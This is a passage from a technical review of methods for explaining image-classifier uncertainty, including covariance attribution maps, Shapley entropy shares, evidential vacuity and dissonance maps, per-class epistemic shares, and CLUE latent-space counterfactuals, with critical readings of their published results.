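The four entries add up to zero, as they should, and so does each column. But a heatmap of the diagonal gives both pixels 0.0625, which adds up to an uncertainty of 0.125 that doesn't exist. The diagonal can also understate the uncertainty. If one model attributes (0.4, 0.4) to the two pixels and the other attributes (0.1, 0.1), their outputs are 0.8 and 0.2 and the variance is 0.09, but the diagonal accounts for only half of it.

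Bley and colleagues nevertheless found that the diagonal did better than the column sums. They trained ensembles of ten networks on seven tabular datasets, replaced the features in order of importance, and measured how quickly the variance fell, with lower scores meaning a faster fall. With layer-wise relevance propagation as the underlying method, the average score was 0.269 for the diagonal and 0.284 for the column sums. Applying the same method directly to the variance gave 0.288, and Integrated Gradients gave 0.333. The diagonal also did best with Monte Carlo dropout. They suggest that joint terms are reliable only close to the original input, and so become unreliable as more features change.

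The test used the 100 most uncertain samples in each dataset. The models' outputs differ most on these samples, so they would almost never include a case like the one above, where the models reach the same output for different reasons. The result supports using the diagonal when models disagree about the answer, but it doesn't show that the diagonal is safe when they agree.

Schiller and colleagues built on this method in 2026 and kept only the diagonal of its matrix. They require the class maps to add up to the prediction, so the full matrix adds up to the variance, but the diagonal does so only if the joint terms off the diagonal sum to zero.

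Bley and colleagues tested the attribution of uncertainty to pixels on images where they knew the cause of the uncertainty. They trained an ensemble of five networks to classify CelebA portraits as male or female, leaving out everyone in glasses, then trained a copy of the ensemble further on the omitted pictures. They did the same with hats. The further training raised accuracy from 97.9% to 98.2% for glasses and from 98.0% to 98.3% for hats. They then compared the diagonal maps from before and after the further training for the 100 test portraits whose uncertainty fell most. The glasses or hats were a primary source of uncertainty at first, and their share fell markedly after the further training.

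A developer could use maps like these to decide which photographs to collect. But Bley and colleagues chose the portraits by how much adding the missing pictures helped, which favours cases where the glasses or hat really was the cause of the uncertainty. They also didn't test any other mapping method on these portraits.

The method also cannot attribute uncertainty to anything missing from the picture. For linear models, Bley and colleagues show that a feature contributes to the uncertainty only if it is present in the input and the models disagree about its effect. If the models disagree because the photograph cuts off the animal's tail, there is no pixel to which the method can attribute that uncertainty. The same limit applies to inputs with a value of zero. In a second demonstration, on electricity prices, Bley and colleagues had to transform the data so that layer-wise relevance propagation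 could attribute any of the uncertainty to zero values.

### Shapley values and other outputs

Watson and colleagues keep the Shapley rule and replace the class score with the entropy. In the version they use for their experiments, the payoff for a set of known features is the average entropy of the prediction when the other features take values from the data. The shares then add up to

$$\sum_j \phi_j = H(Y \mid x) - H(Y \mid X),$$

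the entropy for this input minus the average entropy over all inputs. A positive share means that the feature makes the prediction more uncertain than usual. If the entropy of a photograph is exactly average, its shares cancel out, even when the average is high.

Watson and colleagues tried this on pairs of digits that people often confuse, using Monte Carlo dropout to estimate the uncertainty. On the epistemic maps, the upper loop of a 9 and the downward hook of a 7 reduced uncertainty, while the odd angle and small bottom loop of an 8 increased it. The aleatoric maps were more mixed. They judged these maps by eye, didn't compare them with other methods, and ran their numerical tests on tabular data.

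Other researchers apply the Shapley rule to different measures. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) lists versions that explain the variance of the prediction when the input changes, or the width of a prediction interval. The paper also extends Watson and colleagues' method to outputs with several parts, such as a forecast for each of the next 24 hours. Explaining each part separately gives a share of exactly zero to a feature that affects only how the parts depend on one another. The extension recovers the feature's share, but a classifier that outputs a single label has no such dependence to explain.

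### Pixels that support the class and cause the uncertainty

A bright pixel on an uncertainty map can be good evidence for the predicted class, though a viewer may take it for a defect in the photograph. Wang and colleagues encourage that reading when they call such regions "problematic". *VOICE* (2024), a method that measures how much contrast maps vary, gives the example of a network that is uncertain about a dog because other breeds in the dataset have the same snout. The snout is also evidence for the predicted breed.

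The three patches show how far the two roles can overlap. The table restates the earlier deletion results as the effect of each patch's presence and adds the gradient of the entropy.

| Patch | Effect on probability of "wolf" | Effect on entropy (nats) | Entropy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (muzzle) | +0.087 | −0.288 | −0.116 |
| A (legs) | +0.239 | +0.049 | −0.070 |
| B (tail) | −0.177 | +0.092 | +0.025 |

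The legs are the main evidence for "wolf", but by the deletion measure they also cause uncertainty. An unsigned uncertainty map would mark the legs and the tail in the same way. Marking both would improve the map's score on a blurring test because blurring either one lowers the entropy, even though blurring the legs changes the label.

Signs help if the viewer knows what they refer to. The gradient for the legs is negative because slightly longer legs would make the model more certain, but deleting the legs also makes it more certain. A map based on small changes and a map based on deletion would therefore show the legs in opposite colours. The column sums of the covariance matrix can show signs, but its diagonal can't because a variance is never negative.

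Showing a signed class map beside a signed uncertainty map resolves more of the ambiguity. In the table, the muzzle favours "wolf" slightly and makes the model much more certain. The tail counts against "wolf" and adds uncertainty. The legs also add uncertainty but favour "wolf", so they are one side of a conflict. The pair of maps from a clear wolf and a clear husky also shows this conflict, with the legs bright on one map and the tail bright on the other.

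A viewer cannot tell from any of these displays whether a region is bright because it contains evidence for rival classes or because the model has learned too little about it. Jeong and colleagues compute a separate map for each cause.

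## Separating missing evidence from conflicting evidence

Missing evidence (vacuity) and conflicting evidence (dissonance) call for different responses, so a single uncertainty map is not enough. If a photograph of an animal shows nothing the classifier has learned to recognise, a viewer should suspect the animal belongs to none of the classes. If it shows clear signs of both a wolf and a husky, the animal is probably one of the two, and a closer look at its legs and tail may show which.

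### Evidence, belief and vacuity

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax layer with outputs that cannot be negative. They treat the output for class $k$ as an amount of evidence $e_k$. With $K$ classes,

$$S = \sum_k (e_k + 1), \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad P_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}.$$

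$S$ is the strength, $b_k$ the belief in class $k$, $u$ the vacuity and $P_k$ the class probability. The beliefs and the vacuity add up to 1. With no evidence, the vacuity is 1 and every class has the same probability.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data*, measure conflict between the beliefs as

$$\mathrm{diss} = \sum_i b_i\,\frac{\sum_{j\neq i} b_j\,\mathrm{Bal}(b_i,b_j)}{\sum_{j\neq i} b_j}, \qquad \mathrm{Bal}(b_i,b_j) = 1 - \frac{|b_i-b_j|}{b_i+b_j}.$$

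The balance is 1 when two beliefs are equal and 0 when one of them is zero. If only two beliefs are nonzero, the dissonance is twice the smaller one.

Two predictions with three classes show what the extra numbers add:

| | Little evidence | Much evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for each class | 0.5 | 20 |
| Strength | 4.5 | 63 |
| Belief in each class | 0.111 | 0.317 |
| Vacuity | 0.667 | 0.048 |
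| Dissonance | 0.333 | 0.952 |
| Probability of each class | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the second prediction, every balance is 1, so the dissonance is the sum of the three beliefs. The predictive entropy is 1.10 nats in both columns. Splitting it into aleatoric and epistemic parts helps only a little, because most of it is aleatoric in both (0.91 and 1.08 nats).

Zhao and colleagues tested both measures on six datasets for classifying the nodes of a graph. Dissonance was best at picking out wrong predictions, and vacuity was best at picking out nodes unlike the training data. The results support separating the two, but they don't concern images.

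### What the network learns to count

The network has to learn how much evidence to report. For an image with the correct label $y$ (1 for the right class, 0 for the others), Sensoy and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_k \left[(y_k - P_k)^2 + \frac{P_k(1-P_k)}{S+1}\right]$$

plus a penalty for evidence in favour of wrong classes. The second term rewards a large total of evidence, while the penalty pushes the evidence towards zero when the network can't classify an image correctly. In one demonstration, they gradually rotated a handwritten 1. A softmax network labelled it 2 and then 5 with high probability, whereas the evidential network's vacuity rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

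The network doesn't learn to count similar training images, although the word "evidence" suggests that it does. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that for a wide class of these methods, the ideal output doesn't depend on the size of the training set. For losses based on the logarithm of the class probability, their formula implies that the ideal evidence has the same total for every image, so a clear image of a wolf and an ambiguous one would have the same vacuity. Sensoy and colleagues' squared error leads to a different ideal output, which also doesn't depend on the amount of data.

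Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential networks work as detectors of images unlike the training data. That may be enough to tell an unfamiliar animal from a husky that resembles a wolf. But low vacuity doesn't show that the network has seen many similar animals, and high vacuity doesn't show that more photographs would help.

### From class maps to two uncertainty maps

In June 2026, Jeong and colleagues introduced the Uncertainty Activation Map, which turns the two numbers into heatmaps. They first compute a class map for every class, usually with FullGrad.

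FullGrad takes account of a network's biases, the constants that its units add to their inputs. For a network $f$ whose units set negative values to zero, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, showed that

$$f(x; b) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b.$$

A unit that computes $2x - 1$ outputs 3 when $x = 2$. The input contributes 4 and the bias contributes −1. A convolutional layer adds each bias at every position of a grid, so software can draw that bias's contributions as a map.

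The equation is exact, but Srinivas and Fleuret stress that the heatmap is approximate. To draw it, FullGrad takes absolute values, rescales the input map and each bias map to run from 0 to 1, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them up. In the example, taking absolute values alone would change the total from 3 to 5. The heatmap also omits the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image.

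If $G_k$ is the class map for class $k$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the vacuity map at each pixel is

$$u(x,y) = 1 - \sum_k b_k\,G_k(x,y).$$

For the dissonance map, the software considers every pair of classes with beliefs above 0.1. Jeong and colleagues multiply the balance of the two class maps by their average and by the average belief. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the product simplifies to

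$$D_{ij}(x,y) = \frac{b_i + b_j}{2}\,\min\bigl(G_i(x,y),\,G_j(x,y)\bigr),$$

and the finished map is the average over all pairs. A pixel is bright only if both classes use it, much as in the methods that look for regions two classes share.

Suppose the three patches of the wolf photograph add evidence instead of logits, for totals of 4 for "wolf", 3.8 for "husky" and 0 for "cat". The beliefs are then 0.37, 0.35 and 0, the vacuity is 0.28 and the dissonance is 0.70. The table lists each patch's value on the two maps and what happens to the whole prediction without that patch.

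| Patch | Vacuity map | Dissonance map | Vacuity without it | Dissonance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (muzzle) | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| A (legs) | 0.88 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| B (tail) | 0.91 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Empty background | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

The dissonance map marks the muzzle, and deleting the muzzle reduces the dissonance most. But the deletion replaces conflicting evidence with missing evidence, and the probability of the first-ranked class falls from 0.46 to 0.42. The map leaves the legs and tail blank, although they could help a viewer decide between the animals.

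One of Jeong and colleagues' own examples is nearly identical. For a photograph of a cat, the network assigned beliefs of 0.37 to "dog" and 0.35 to "cat", with a vacuity of 0.28. With ten classes, "dog" therefore ranks first with a probability of about 0.40. The dissonance map marked the face and upper body, where the two animals look alike. This shows why the network confused them, but not which features would identify the animal as a cat.

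### Exact decomposition and the softmax ambiguity

Jeong and colleagues present FullGrad's exact decomposition as a solution to the softmax ambiguity, a shift shared by all logits that can distort saliency maps of a single logit. But the logit that FullGrad decomposes still contains the shift. Srinivas and Fleuret, who developed FullGrad, list it in their 2020 paper on the ambiguity as one of the methods that rely on individual logits.

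The evidence outputs remove the ambiguity. The two predictions with equal probabilities in the first table differ by such a shift, with 19.5 added to the evidence for every class. A softmax network's training loss would be the same for both. Sensoy and colleagues' loss, with its penalty at full weight, is 0.91 for the first and 3.9 for the second, whichever class is correct. When the outputs are unequal, a shift also changes the probabilities. For example, adding 5 to each evidence value for the wolf photograph lowers the probability of "wolf" from 0.46 to 0.39.

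Some implementations, such as the software library *probly* (2026), exponentiate the network's outputs to get the evidence. Adding the same constant to every output then multiplies the evidence for every class by the same factor. This changes the vacuity, so the ambiguity doesn't return. Integrated Gradients and SHAP would benefit from evidence outputs just as much, so the ambiguity is no reason to prefer FullGrad.

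### The location of an absence

A bright pixel on the vacuity map is one that the classes with high belief hardly use, which doesn't mean that it makes the network uncertain. If a network gives "wolf" a belief of 0.95 and no other class any belief, the vacuity of the image is only 0.05, but a patch of plain snow that "wolf" doesn't use still gets the maximum value of 1. The vacuity map is then the wolf map with bright and dark swapped, so it adds no information about which pixels matter.

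The values don't divide the vacuity among the pixels either. Because no rescaled class map exceeds 1, every pixel's value is at least as high as the vacuity of the whole image. In the wolf photograph, the lowest possible value is 0.28, so the average over the pixels is higher than the vacuity unless every pixel is at that minimum.

Deletion doesn't locate the missing evidence. In the three-patch example, no deletion lowers the vacuity, because each patch only adds evidence. In a real network, however, an unfamiliar object may suppress evidence from the rest of the picture, and covering the object would then lower the vacuity. The map doesn't test for this. Like the covariance maps, it also can't mark a tail that is outside the frame.

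Jeong and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. Their method computes beliefs from the whole image and then spreads them over the pixels, so it can't show that a dog's face, seen alone, would give strong evidence while its half-hidden body would give little. They suggest dividing the image into 50 to 100 regions and running the network on each one separately. This would give each region its own vacuity, but it would take 50 to 100 runs per image. But an isolated region is an unusual input, so its high vacuity might come from the masking.

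The network's scores can also indicate conflicting evidence where a person would see missing knowledge. For a photograph of the Statue of Liberty with a parachutist, the beliefs were 0.47 for "parachute" and 0.33 for "church". The dataset had no class for statues, but vacuity was only 0.21 and dissonance was 0.65. The network had treated the statue as evidence for a church. A viewer who relied on these two scores would try to decide between a parachute and a church, although neither label describes the statue.

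### Results on five datasets

Jeong and colleagues tested the maps on digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), small photographs (CIFAR-10), larger photographs from ten easy ImageNet classes (Imagenette) and brain scans showing four stages of Alzheimer's disease. They compared FullGrad with Integrated Gradients and SHAP by deleting pixels from brightest to darkest, then in reverse.

The table shows the average change under the first order minus the average change under the second. A more negative number is better for vacuity, because deleting the darkest pixels should remove evidence and raise vacuity. A more positive number is better for dissonance.

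| Dataset | Vacuity: FullGrad | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | Dissonance: FullGrad | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −0.42 | −0.53 | −0.57 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.10 | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| SVHN | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.16 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Imagenette | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.09 | +0.23 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Alzheimer's | −0.04 | −0.62 | −0.54 | +0.02 | +0.38 | −0.06 |

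FullGrad does best for dissonance on the three sets of colour photographs, but for vacuity it is clearly behind on three of the five datasets. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to FullGrad's weighting by activations, which suppresses the weakly responding regions that a vacuity map should mark. The vacuity results are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that FullGrad provides the most reliable foundation.

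Their summary also makes FullGrad look better than the table does. They report averages of −0.17 for vacuity and +0.14 for dissonance over all five datasets, but these figures match the averages for only the first four. With the Alzheimer's scans included, FullGrad averages −0.15 and +0.11, compared with −0.30 and +0.15 for Integrated Gradients.

The test provides little evidence about uncertain images, because Jeong and colleagues used correctly classified images and chose those with the highest belief. In such images, most of the belief is in one class, so the vacuity map is close to an inverted class map, and the test mainly repeats a test of class maps. They expected that deleting the brightest pixels on the vacuity map would reduce the vacuity, but it rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and method, perhaps because these images had little vacuity to begin with. The dissonance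 results for MNIST and the Alzheimer's scans come from only 5 and 33 images, respectively.

The numbers for one of the brain scans are also inconsistent. Jeong and colleagues report beliefs of 0.49 and 0.36 for two early stages and a vacuity of 0.37, which add up to 1.22 instead of 1. If the beliefs are right, the vacuity is at most 0.15, and the scan shows conflicting evidence and little missing evidence.

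### Dividing epistemic uncertainty among classes

Another way to make uncertainty more specific is to ask which classes the models disagree about. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble, or of repeated runs of one network with random weights, among the classes. If $\mu_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ over the models, its share is

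$$C_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(P_k)}{2\mu_k}.$$

The formula comes from approximating the entropy by a quadratic function near the average prediction. The second derivative of $-P_k \log P_k$ is $-1/P_k$, which is why the formula divides by the mean. The approximation has no terms that mix two classes, so it splits into one share per class, and the shares add up to roughly the mutual information.

Dividing by the mean matters for improbable classes. A class with an average probability of 0.01 can't have a variance above about 0.01, however much the models disagree. Suppose one model gives wolf, husky and coyote probabilities of 0.55, 0.43 and 0.02, and another gives 0.45, 0.43 and 0.12. The variance is 0.0025 for both "wolf" and "coyote". But the second model's probability for "coyote" is six times the first's, and the share for "coyote" is 0.018 nats, compared with 0.0025 for "wolf". The shares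 add up to 0.020, close to the exact mutual information of 0.022.

The approximation is least reliable when a class's probability is low and its distribution across the models is skewed. Toure and Stephens therefore advise caution when the ratio of the expansion's next term to $C_k$ exceeds about 0.3. The mutual information can also be split exactly among the classes, but each class's share goes to zero as its average probability does, so this split can hide disagreement about a rare class.

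The main test used 39,970 photographs of the retina, graded for diabetic eye disease. The software defers the most uncertain images to a doctor, and the test measures how often the network labels a serious case as mild among the remaining images. The table gives the area under the curve of this error rate across all deferral rates, where lower is better. The second score is the larger $C_k$ of the two serious grades. The third is a fallback that requires a mild and a serious grade to both be uncertain, and the probability of one to rise as the other falls between runs.

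| Score used for deferral | Network with random weights | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.425 |
| Largest $C_k$ of a serious grade | 0.285 | 0.419 |
| Fallback score | 0.416 | 0.197 |

With the first kind of network, using $C_k$ reduced the area by about a third. At a deferral rate of 20%, the network missed 30.2% of the serious cases it kept when using $C_k$, compared with 33.9% when using mutual information. With dropout, $C_k$ had almost no advantage. The fallback did best both with dropout and with an ensemble of five networks. The best score to use therefore depends on how the developer estimates the uncertainty.

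Each grade's share of the uncertainty can distinguish errors that have similar mutual information. When the network labelled the most serious grade as healthy, mutual information averaged 0.024 nats, and most of the uncertainty concerned the second most serious grade. When it labelled the most serious grade as the second most serious, mutual information averaged 0.027 nats, but the healthy grade's share was higher.

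When there are many classes, dividing by small mean values can inflate the total. On CIFAR-100, the shares added up to 1.17 times the mutual information for one network and 1.89 times for Monte Carlo dropout. The method also covers only disagreement between models, so it can't explain the uncertainty when all the models agree that classes are tied.

The shares identify which classes are in doubt, but not where in the image the doubt comes from. A developer could use them to choose which class maps to compare. In the example above, the shares would lead the developer to include "coyote", which a comparison of the two most probable classes would leave out. Toure and Stephens did not test this combination.

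## Showing what change to the image would make the model certain

A heatmap can mark the top of a handwritten digit as a source of uncertainty, but the viewer still has to guess what is wrong with it. Some researchers think software should instead show a similar, realistic image that the model would be certain about, along with the difference between the two images. If the original digit has a small gap at the top and the altered one doesn't, the viewer can see that the gap matters.

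An altered image can also show what an uncertainty map can't mark, such as a tail outside the frame. Antorán and colleagues, who developed CLUE, add that SHAP and LIME require the user to choose a class, which is awkward when several classes have similar probabilities. CLUE doesn't require this, because it only searches for an image that the model is certain about.

The altered image is a counterfactual, but most counterfactual methods alter an image to change the predicted label. If "wolf" has a probability of 0.41 and "husky" 0.38, a tiny change to the photograph can make "husky" the top label and leave the model just as uncertain.

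### How CLUE finds the altered image

CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations) uses a variational autoencoder, the kind of generative model that Perez and colleagues used for their uncertainty maps. The encoder turns the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit into a code of 20 numbers, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. The latent space is the space of all possible codes.

Let $x_0$ be the uncertain image and $\mu(z)$ the image that the decoder produces from a code $z$. CLUE looks for the code that minimises

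$$L(z) = H(\mu(z)) + \lambda\,\lVert \mu(z) - x_0 \rVert_1.$$

The term $H$ is the model's uncertainty about the decoded image, usually its predictive entropy. The other term is the sum of the absolute changes in all the pixels, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. Antorán and colleagues set $\lambda$ to about 0.03 for digits, so turning one black pixel white adds as much to the total as 0.03 nats of entropy.

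The search starts from the encoder's code for the original image. The software decodes it, runs the classifier on the result and computes $L$. It then passes the gradient of $L$ back through the classifier and the decoder, adjusts the code slightly to lower $L$, and repeats. It stops after 35 rounds, or earlier if the improvement stays below 1% of the starting value for three rounds in a row.

To display the result, the software subtracts the original image from the altered one and squares each pixel's difference, keeping its sign. Squaring turns a difference of 0.9 into 0.81 but a difference of 0.1 into 0.01, which hides most of the decoder's small copying errors. One colour shows what to add to the image and another shows what to erase.

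### Why the search doesn't change pixels directly

A simpler method would change the pixels directly until the entropy falls. When Antorán and colleagues took one such step, the image of the digit gained a pattern of noise, even in places that are black in every digit, and the model became confident. The result is an adversarial example, an image with changes that mean nothing to people but strongly affect the model. *DiG-IN* (2024) notes that finding a counterfactual for an image and making an adversarial example are very similar optimisation problems.

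On real digits, the pixel step lowered the entropy by 0.60 nats on average, almost as much as CLUE (0.63). But the images it produced were much further from the nearest training image, 6.9 on average compared with 4.4 for CLUE. A fall in entropy therefore doesn't show that an explanation is good.

*Clarity* (2022) found a similar problem when it compared methods for turning a 5 into a 1. The methods that worked on pixels clearly changed the image but hardly changed its code, so they did not meaningfully change the digit.

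CLUE can't add arbitrary noise to the image, because it changes only the 20 numbers in the image's code, and most codes near those of real digits decode to something like a digit. Codes in the gaps between clusters of digits decode to poor images, but the classifier tends to be uncertain about those images, so minimizing uncertainty tends to steer the search away from them.

### A digit between 4 and 9

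Suppose a handwritten digit has a nearly closed top, and the model gives "4" a probability of 0.55 and "9" a probability of 0.45. Erasing 8 pixels would open the top, and drawing 5 would close it. The table gives invented probabilities for the altered digits, on the assumption that the decoder copies everything else perfectly.

| Change | Most probable digit | Entropy (nats) | $L$ with $\lambda = 0.03$ | $L$ with $\lambda = 0.04$ |
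|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 (0.55) | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| Open the top | 4 (0.98) | 0.098 | 0.338 | 0.418 |
| Close the top | 9 (0.95) | 0.199 | 0.349 | 0.399 |

With a weight of 0.03, the best answer is a 4 with an open top, and the difference image marks the 8 pixels to erase. This tells the viewer that the model's uncertainty depends on the top of the digit and not, for example, on its slant. But with a weight of 0.04, the best answer is a 9. A viewer who sees only one altered image could mistake it for the model's prediction of the true digit, even though a small change in the weight would have produced the other image.

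The altered image also doesn't show why the gap affects the model's uncertainty. Perhaps many people write 4s and 9s that look like this, or perhaps the training set contained few 4s with closed tops. Antorán and colleagues created the second situation for a small user study. They trained a model on only the digits 4, 7 and 9, after removing the 4s with closed tops and 520 sevens with a dash through the stem. The model had high epistemic uncertainty about the kinds of digits they removed. A good explanation would open the top of the 4 or erase the dash, but they didn't measure how often CLUE did so.

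### Tests with artificial data

To test whether the altered inputs are less ambiguous, Antorán and colleagues needed to know the true probability of each label. They trained a generative model on real data to produce inputs and labels together, and treated its label probabilities as the true ones. They used artificial data from this model to train a classifier and CLUE's autoencoder, then altered new artificial inputs about which the classifier was uncertain. If a change only makes the classifier more confident, the label should remain as ambiguous as before under the generative model. Epistemic uncertainty is a property of the classifier and has no true value in the data, so they tested reductions in it by measuring how much the classifier's error fell.

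"Getting a CLUE: A Method for Explaining Uncertainty Estimates" compares CLUE with the single gradient step and with U-FIDO, which hides some of the input's features and fills them in with the values a generative model expects. The score combines the uncertainty removed with the size of the change, and runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Each pair of numbers gives the score for epistemic uncertainty first, then for aleatoric.

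| Dataset | CLUE | U-FIDO | Gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law students' grades | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.36 / 0.51 | 0.70 / 0.67 |
| Criminal reoffending | 0.71 / 0.18 | 0.71 / 0.31 | 0.71 / 0.13 |
| Wine quality | 0.01 / 0.14 | 0.22 / 0.02 | 0.69 / 0.03 |
| Credit card default | 0.52 / 0.29 | 0.45 / 0.63 | 0.63 / 0.50 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.26 / 0.27 | 0.38 / 0.50 | 0.66 / 0.68 |

CLUE is clearly best on the digits, the only images in the test. On the tabular data, it comes first in two of the eight comparisons, while U-FIDO comes first in four. The score is defined so that an unchanged input gets 0.71, and the gradient step does barely better than that on the digits.

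In a second comparison, Antorán and colleagues replaced the size of the change with a measure of how realistic the altered input was. They write that CLUE did best in 8 of 10 cases, but by their published scores it came first in six and tied with the others in a seventh. CLUE was again the best method on digits.

The artificial data come from a kind of autoencoder, which could favour methods that use one. Antorán and colleagues reply that such models are very flexible and that U-FIDO uses one too. They also got similar results on real data. But handwritten digits are simple images, and CLUE's difference image did poorly on small colour photographs in Wang and colleagues' blurring test. This may be partly because blurring can remove a feature but can't add a missing one.

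### Several answers instead of one

When several changes work about equally well, the software can show more than one. Antorán and colleagues suggested repeating the search from slightly different starting codes, and their altered versions of a single digit often belonged to different classes. A few searches did not lower the entropy much.

Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *δ-CLUE*, made this more systematic by restricting the search to codes within a distance $\delta$ of the original. Whenever a step left this region, the software moved the code back to the region's edge. They ran 100 searches from different starting points for each of the eight MNIST test images their model was most uncertain about. When $\delta$ was small, the searches typically found only one class. A larger $\delta$ gave more classes and lower uncertainty, but the images resembled the original less. One image, for example,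 could be changed so that the model confidently classified it as either a 7 or a 9.

Ley and colleagues also turn the answers into a distribution over labels, giving more weight to classes that the search can reach at a lower cost. These weights summarise the alternatives, but they aren't probabilities that the labels are correct, because the costs depend on $\delta$ and $\lambda$.

Many of the 100 answers are near-duplicates. Ley and colleagues therefore developed ∇-CLUE, which searches for ten altered images at once and rewards differences between them. The reward is the determinant of a matrix with the entries $K_{ij} = 1/(1 + d_{ij})$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two codes. For two images, the determinant is

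$$1 - \frac{1}{(1+d)^2},$$

which is 0 for identical codes, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3. The reward made the answers more varied by almost every measure they tried, at the cost of somewhat higher uncertainty. It also needed fewer searches than δ-CLUE to reach the same variety.

GLAM-CLUE, from the same paper, reduces computing time by learning one shift $\theta$ in latent space for a whole group of images, such as all 4s the model is uncertain about. Training looks for a small shift that moves the decoded images close to 4s the model is certain about. The software then encodes each new image, adds $\theta$ and decodes the result. This took 0.024 seconds per digit, compared with 4.68 seconds for CLUE. Learning the shift took 17.6 seconds, so the method saves time from the fourth image onwards. The shift worked better when Ley and colleagues learned it from images that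 CLUE had already altered, but producing those images takes extra time.

After the shift, the model classified 98% of the uncertain 4s as 4s, compared with 87% after CLUE. But the test favored GLAM-CLUE, because the researchers knew the images were 4s and applied a shift designed to produce 4s. The viewer doesn't know the correct class of a new image. Ley and colleagues suggest trying the shifts for several likely classes and keeping the best result, which again leaves a choice between answers. A single shift may also be too simple for a varied group of images.

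### What the generative model can't draw

CLUE can show only images that its decoder can produce. If the decoder can't draw a dash through a 7, the dash disappears as soon as the software encodes and decodes the digit, whether or not it made the classifier uncertain. Antorán and colleagues observed this with small autoencoders. Just encoding and decoding an uncertain digit lowered the classifier's entropy considerably, and the difference image then highlighted whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce.

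They found that larger autoencoders preserve more of the original uncertainty and lead to smaller changes. They also point out that a generative model can learn from unlabelled images, which are easier to collect. A developer can check whether copying the image through the autoencoder lowers the uncertainty by computing the entropy of the model's prediction for the original image, its plain copy and the final altered image. If most of the fall happens between the original and the copy, the explanation mainly describes the autoencoder.

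An image that belongs to none of the classes causes a different problem. Antorán and colleagues write that CLUE returns the nearest familiar equivalent. If the classifier's only classes are wolf and husky, CLUE might turn a photograph of a fox into one of a wolf. The difference image would then show the fox's features as defects in a wolf, when the right conclusion is that the classifier has no class for foxes.

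A good generative model can also hide a fault in the classifier. Suppose the classifier relies on snow to recognise wolves. A pixel search might show that adding white is enough to make it certain, whereas CLUE might return a realistic wolf in the snow, and a viewer would probably think the wolf had made the classifier certain. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) argues that a counterfactual should above all be faithful to the classifier, and should look realistic only to the extent that the classifier has learned what realistic data look like. On this view, an odd-looking image can be a useful warning. The warning is most useful to developers, since a doctor or another user can do little with a pattern of noise.

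### Evidence that isn't in the photograph

The method invents the stroke that turns the ambiguous digit into a 9. On a medical scan, it could sharpen a vague shadow into a clear tumour, and a doctor might remember the tumour better than the shadow. Showing the original beside the altered image helps, as does showing a second altered image in which the shadow has disappeared. Together, the images show that the scan alone doesn't establish whether there is a tumour.

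Antorán and colleagues also tried adding a term to the objective to keep the class probabilities close to the original ones. The stronger this term, the less often the predicted class changed, but the search generally removed less uncertainty. With a moderately strong term on digits, the model classified the altered images correctly more often than the originals, so the added strokes were often the right ones. This improvement in accuracy didn't appear on the other datasets.

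Another way to avoid inventing evidence is to show a real image. Zhu and colleagues used training examples as counterfactuals because generated ones may not be realistic. But a real example also tends to differ from the original in irrelevant ways. Ley and colleagues tried showing the nearest training digit that the model was certain about, and found it was much further from the original than CLUE's altered digit. A viewer would have to work out which of the many differences mattered.

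### Photographs and diffusion models

Ley and colleagues left small colour photographs and portraits to future work, saying that these images would fully test CLUE and its extensions. One difficulty is measuring the distance between images, since moving a digit by five pixels greatly changes its pixel-by-pixel distance from the original without changing what it shows. Another is that autoencoders tend to produce blurry images. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes diffusion models as the new standard for this reason. A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise step by step. To make a counterfactual, the software steers these steps towards a target class.

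These methods work on natural photographs. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025), for example, reports results on ImageNet and on high-resolution portraits. But they are designed to change the label. *MaskDiME* (2026) describes the aim as finding what must change for the model "to decide differently". No published method from 2025 or 2026 seems to use a diffusion model to remove a classifier's uncertainty about a natural photograph.

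Some recent work combines counterfactuals and uncertainty estimates for other purposes. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) uses diffusion models as the classifiers. They produce counterfactual images and uncertainty estimates, but the images show what a different diagnosis would look like, such as healthy skin in place of a melanoma. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lowers epistemic and then aleatoric uncertainty while searching for a counterfactual with a different label, to make the result plausible and robust. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Schut, Costabello and colleagues, 2021) had already used the classifier's uncertainty in this way, partly to avoid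 a separate generative model, which may not suit complex datasets.

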